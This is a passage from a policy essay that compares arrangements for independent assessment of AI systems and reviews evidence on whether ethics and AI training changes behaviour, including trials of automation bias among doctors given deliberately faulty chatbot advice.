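The insiders' knowledge is a good reason to have them write the first draft of an assessment, but not to let them make the final judgment, because an outsider with enough access can learn most of what they know, as METR did in eleven weeks.

### What independence requires

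Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes expertise and independence among the company's criteria for evaluators, and says under independence that they should not hold equity in the company. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but New York's auditors meet a similar test, and presumably many of Gujarat's did too. The evidence points to four further conditions: somebody other than the firm chooses the assessor, the assessor's income does not depend on the firm's goodwill, the assessor can see what the firm sees, and the firm cannot stop the assessor from publishing.

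| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor can see | Who publishes the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The factory's emissions | Nobody; they go to the regulator |
| New York City's hiring law | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Data that the employer or vendor supplies | Employer, in summary |
| EU notified bodies | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Technical file and data; the model if necessary | Nobody; authorities learn the outcome |
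| FDA device review | The law | Taxpayers and fixed fees from developers | The submission, plus whatever reviewers ask for | FDA, in summary |
| China's chatbot filings | The state | The state | The developer's file and the running service | Nobody |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | A great deal, but Anthropic can refuse requests | METR, after redactions |

The FDA comes closest to meeting all four, and its example shows that whether a firm pays its reviewer matters less than whether it can choose one. Device makers pay the agency a fee for each review, but they can't go to a more lenient reviewer instead. Under the EU's rules, a developer can look for a notified body that suits it, much as American companies could shop among medical review boards.

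No current rule meets all four for frontier models. The EU's code for general-purpose models asks its signatories to bring in outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer appoints them. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal requirement. The Illinois audit law and the two California bills on assessors should make auditors better qualified, although developers would probably still choose among them. Government testers in Britain and the United States don't depend on developers for money but still need their permission to test.

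The easiest problems to fix would be who chooses the assessors and who pays them. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could appoint the assessors and have a second team repeat part of their work. Redaction is harder to fix because some of the secrets are legitimate, but someone other than the developer could still decide what to remove, or at least read the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Congress should demand the unredacted METR report and subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A standing arrangement with a few officials who have security clearances would be less dramatic and would also cover companies that never invited METR in.

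## Does training change what people do?

The triage chatbot's safety case depends on nurses noticing three of every four emergencies it underrates. An independent assessor can check whether they do, but checking will not make them notice more. Supporters of training expect a course to do that.

After the course, the hospital could measure four outcomes. It could test a nurse's knowledge by asking which complaints the chatbot tends to underrate, and her reasoning by describing an invented patient and asking what she would do. It could also count how often she overrules the chatbot at work when it is wrong, and how many patients come to harm.

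A course can improve people's knowledge or reasoning without changing what they do, and changing what they do may not improve outcomes. A nurse may know that the chatbot misreads "indigestion", spot the mistake in an exercise, and still accept the chatbot's low urgency rating on a night when thirty people are waiting. If she does overrule it, the patient benefits only if a doctor is free. Most studies measure only knowledge and reasoning, because these are easy to test in a classroom.

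### Reading an effect size

Researchers often compare courses by an effect size called d. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose untrained nurses average 60 out of 100 on a test, trained nurses average 65, and the standard deviation is 10. Then d is 5/10, or 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained nurse scores higher than 69 per cent of the untrained ones. But a trained nurse picked at random would outscore a randomly picked untrained one only 64 per cent of the time, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

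By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. The labels are the same whatever the researchers measured, but a small reduction in deaths matters more than a large rise in quiz scores. *Does GP training in depression care affect patient outcome?*, a review that uses the convention, assessed courses for family doctors by their patients' outcomes. Studies of ethics teaching hardly ever measure how the teaching affects the people whom the trainees serve.

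### Courses for scientists

Most of the evidence on ethics teaching comes from courses for scientists, which American funding bodies began to require in the early 1990s. A 2009 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 26 evaluations of such courses, found a modest overall benefit. Courses built on cases and practice did better than others, and separate seminars did better than lessons inside ordinary courses. The second finding is evidence against Harvard's approach of teaching ethics within computer science courses, although the evaluations compared different courses rather than two versions of the same one.

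In 2017 Logan Watts and colleagues pooled a larger set of studies. The average effect size (d) was 0.78 for knowledge but only 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. Courses shorter than eight hours had larger effects (0.61) than those of 16 hours or more (0.39). The short courses may have been tested more often on knowledge, which is easier to raise, so this difference doesn't show that less teaching is better.

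A stricter meta-analysis from 2021 covered 30 studies of courses in research integrity and separated the outcomes, using a version of d that corrects for small samples:

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% range | Results pooled | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 28 | 1,086 |
| Judgement in ethical problems | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 23 | 803 |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 13 | 407 |
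| Attitudes | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 6 | 184 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.03 | 5 | 121 |

The figure for behaviour is the highest in the table but the least reliable. It comes from only 121 people. The measure also combined what people did with what they planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it, and a course can easily make people more confident without changing how they act.

The teaching method made a large difference to judgement. Courses that asked learners how they would personally deal with a concrete problem, including the emotions and pressures involved, had an average effect of 0.63. Courses in which learners discussed cases more impersonally had an average effect of 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero, although many teachers consider such discussion the best way to teach ethics. Compulsory courses also taught people less than voluntary ones, perhaps because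 volunteers are keener. This is a discouraging sign for how well laws that make employers train everybody will work.

*Review of Instructional Approaches in Ethics Education* (2017) similarly found an effect of 0.50 for courses that teach a process for making professional decisions and 0.31 for general discussion. Results from business are mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* found that 25 programmes had minimal impact. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) was more favourable to focused workshops, but found considerable problems with the tests researchers used to judge them.

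Those problems are widespread. In *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026) searched 162 articles for tests used to judge whether research-integrity courses work. They found 15 tests related to research practice with any published evidence of reliability or validity, and the evidence was strong for only three. Averaging many poor measurements can produce a result that looks precise but is wrong.

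Some attempts to improve conduct may backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an exercise that did not have the intended effect and tended to make researchers rationalise bad practices. It also cites courses that left people overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems. A nurse who leaves a course sure she would never miss a heart attack may check the chatbot less carefully than before.

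### Watching what people do

A few researchers have observed conduct directly. *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics* describes an earlier study of medical students presenting patients at morning meetings. After a 12-hour workshop and three months of sessions with ethics teachers, the students followed several rules, such as leaving out details that identified the patient, in more than 75 per cent of cases. The study measured behaviour at work, but the students knew their ethics teachers might be listening.

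In the best experiment of this kind, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. It stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity.

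So an ordinary ethics class can change what people do, at least for a while. But a student who decides against a burger can order something else without anyone losing money or missing a deadline, whereas an engineer who decides that a product is unfair usually has to persuade a manager.

### A code of ethics for programmers

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 invented dilemmas to 63 student and 105 professional software developers, who imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and showed them a short version. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants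 chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the dilemmas, for students or professionals. In one dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. On those figures, the code could have lowered the share willing to cheat by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 24. The comparison group had also just read that its employer cared about ethics, and reading a page of principles is hardly training. The result is therefore good evidence against expecting much from handing out a code, but weak evidence about a proper course. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, still thought the ACM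 should maintain a robust code, according to his university (NC State, 2018).

In a more hopeful side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This fits the finding that concrete problems teach better than general principles. But students who follow the news may simply be more careful, so it does not prove that learning about the scandal changed anyone's answer. Telling the story to half of a class would be an easy way to test this.

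All of these answers were about what people would do, not what they did. The researchers had first tried to interview people about their own ethical decisions at work, but found them uncomfortable with the subject.

There is even less evidence on courses in AI ethics. Aucouturier and Grinbaum adjusted their course for ethics committees in response to participants' feedback, but did not report whether the participants became better reviewers. They could test this by giving half of a class the invented antiviral project before the course and the other half after it, then comparing how many in each half notice the plan to publish dangerous data. No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed people from an AI ethics course into their work.

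### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Much better experiments exist for operators, because researchers can test for automation bias by giving them wrong advice on purpose and seeing who follows it. This bias is not simply laziness. Accepting the rating of a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time is usually sensible, and a nurse who rechecks everything will keep other patients waiting.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced radiologists did much better, but their share still fell from 82.3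 to 45.5 per cent.

Those radiologists had professional experience, which is different from training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can and cannot do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

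Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. Three doctors scored the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice.

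The harm in the faulty cases was probably greater than these averages suggest. The second group received faulty advice on only three of the six patients, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the patients with faulty advice. Consulting the model was also voluntary, and about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

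The 2025 trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, in which case the course halved the loss. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors trained in AI, has the same limitation, because it measures the effect of using a model rather than the effect of training. The 2025 trial does show that a serious problem remains after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most operators will ever get.

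There are also signs of the problem in doctors' ordinary work, outside of tests. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a small pilot, covering 100 hospital admissions, in which junior doctors edited summaries of each patient's stay. They changed the AI-written summaries less than the doctor-written ones, although senior doctors later found more errors in the AI summaries.

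### Changing the screen instead of the person

If people cannot learn to resist wrong advice completely, designers can try to make the advice easier to question. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors in Pakistan, again trained in AI, diagnosed six invented patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Participants needed at least ten hours of training that included practice in evaluating a model's output, according to Decentrialz's copy of the trial's registration.

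Half of the doctors saw two extra cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The cues take a few seconds to read and produced a useful gain on top of training. But the trial tested both together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light is also another automated signal that people may follow too readily. When all three models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and doctors may be even less likely to look further.

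A simpler change is to ask for the operator's own view first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports research in which both doctors and the public deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The hospital could therefore have the tablet hide the chatbot's rating until the nurse has entered hers. This would take some extra time, but the safety case already relies on a nurse looking at every patient.

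Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's output helps people catch its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more. In another experiment, explanations helped physicians find and correct a language model's errors. Whether explanations help may depend on whether the reader knows enough to recognize a bad one. In a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high at the higher level of training as at the lower. The sample is too small to take that figure literally, but the result, like the mammogram study, suggests that knowing medicine protects doctors at least as much as knowing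 about AI.

### Ben Green's argument against human oversight

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, draws a more radical conclusion from such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. Worse, he thought, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can justify buying software it would otherwise have had to reject by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

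Suppose the disability benefit system wrongly recommends refusing one applicant in ten. The public might find that error rate intolerable if the system made decisions alone. The same system sounds acceptable when a trained officer signs each decision, even if the officer overturns hardly any of the mistakes. In that case, the officer makes the system easier to defend but barely safer.

Green wanted an agency to justify in advance why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. He also wanted the public to be able to review the justification and the evidence before the agency starts using the algorithm. He did not propose letting the software decide alone.

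People can catch mistakes, especially when they have information the system lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against what the caller said and the family's records, whereas the doctors in the Pakistani trials had only a written case.

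That study shows that human oversight is not always an empty gesture, but Green's main demand still stands, because only measurement could show that the hotline's staff were catching errors. Most rules on oversight require a competent person to be present but don't require a count of the errors that person catches. The triage chatbot's safety case meets Green's standard better than most, since it states the rate at which nurses catch errors and lapses if they fall too far below it.

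### Knowledge or power

Critics of ethics training for developers object that many engineers already know what is wrong with a product but lack the power to change it.

David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023). Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve these, because the company's incentives worked against a fix or because they could not afford to lose their jobs. The researchers concluded that ethics programmes should help people recognise problems and also gain the collective power to act on them.

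Ethics staff report similar trouble. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed such workers at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found three main obstacles. Product launches took priority, companies rewarded quantifiable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. This made raising a concern personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021), who interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, also found that an organisation's structure could help or hinder this work. The safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made a similar complaint about fear of raising concerns.

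These studies are convincing evidence that people lack the power to act on ethical concerns, but they cannot show that most engineers know enough to notice ethical problems. The researchers interviewed people who already had concerns or worked on ethics, which left out engineers who never noticed a problem. The developers of the software that used cost as a measure of patients' needs, for example, would probably have been left out. Interviewees may also prefer to blame a failure on a manager's indifference rather than on their own weak argument.

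Both explanations are probably right for different mistakes. Training should help with a problem that nobody on the team has noticed and that is easy to fix, such as a missing test case. It will do little when everyone knows about the problem but fixing it would delay the launch by three months. In that case, somebody needs the power to stop the project, such as a committee that can refuse a launch or a funder that withholds money until the researchers respond, as at Stanford.

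The US Veterans Health Administration combined training with such changes in surgery. It taught whole operating teams to challenge one another when they saw a risk, and had them introduce briefings before operations and discussions afterwards. This gave nurses a reason to speak up and a set time when the surgeon had to listen. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent at the 74 hospitals that had completed the programme and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals were not assigned at random, and nobody can separate the effect of the teaching from that of the new routines, but this is one of the few studies to measure harm.

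### What to rely on, and what to test

A short course can reliably teach nurses the facts about their hospital's chatbot and how to operate it. If they practise on realistic cases, they should also handle similar cases somewhat better in a test. The hospital should not assume from a pass that staff will catch any particular share of errors on the ward, and employers in general should not expect a course to make staff defy them.

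The largest gap in the evidence on operators is that nobody has properly compared how trained and untrained people respond to the same wrong advice at work. Twenty hospitals that use the triage chatbot could run this comparison. Ten, chosen at random, would give their nurses a course with practice on the chatbot's real mistakes, and the other ten would give their nurses only the instructions. Half of the hospitals in each group would also hide the chatbot's rating until the nurse had entered her own. A doctor would recheck every patient soon afterwards to protect the patients and find the errors the nurses had missed.

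If trained nurses catch three in four errors and untrained nurses catch half, about 55 errors in each group would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a hospital has 50 emergencies a week and the chatbot underrates 4 per cent of them, that makes two errors a week, so ten hospitals would produce 55 in under three weeks. But the trial should run for about six months, because hospitals differ and nurses learn from their colleagues. It should also measure the nurses again a year later, when they have forgotten the course and got used to the chatbot.

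To test training for developers, researchers could pay 200 small teams to build a program that selects patients for extra care, using data in which cost is a tempting but unfair measure of need. Half of the teams would first take a course with practice on similar problems. Within both the trained and untrained groups, half of the teams would have a client who invites objections, and the rest would have a client who mentions only the deadline. The researchers would count how many teams notice the problem, how many raise it, and how many deliver the unfair program anyway. If trained teams notice the problem more often but still deliver the program when the client mentions only the deadline, that would support the critics' argument about power.
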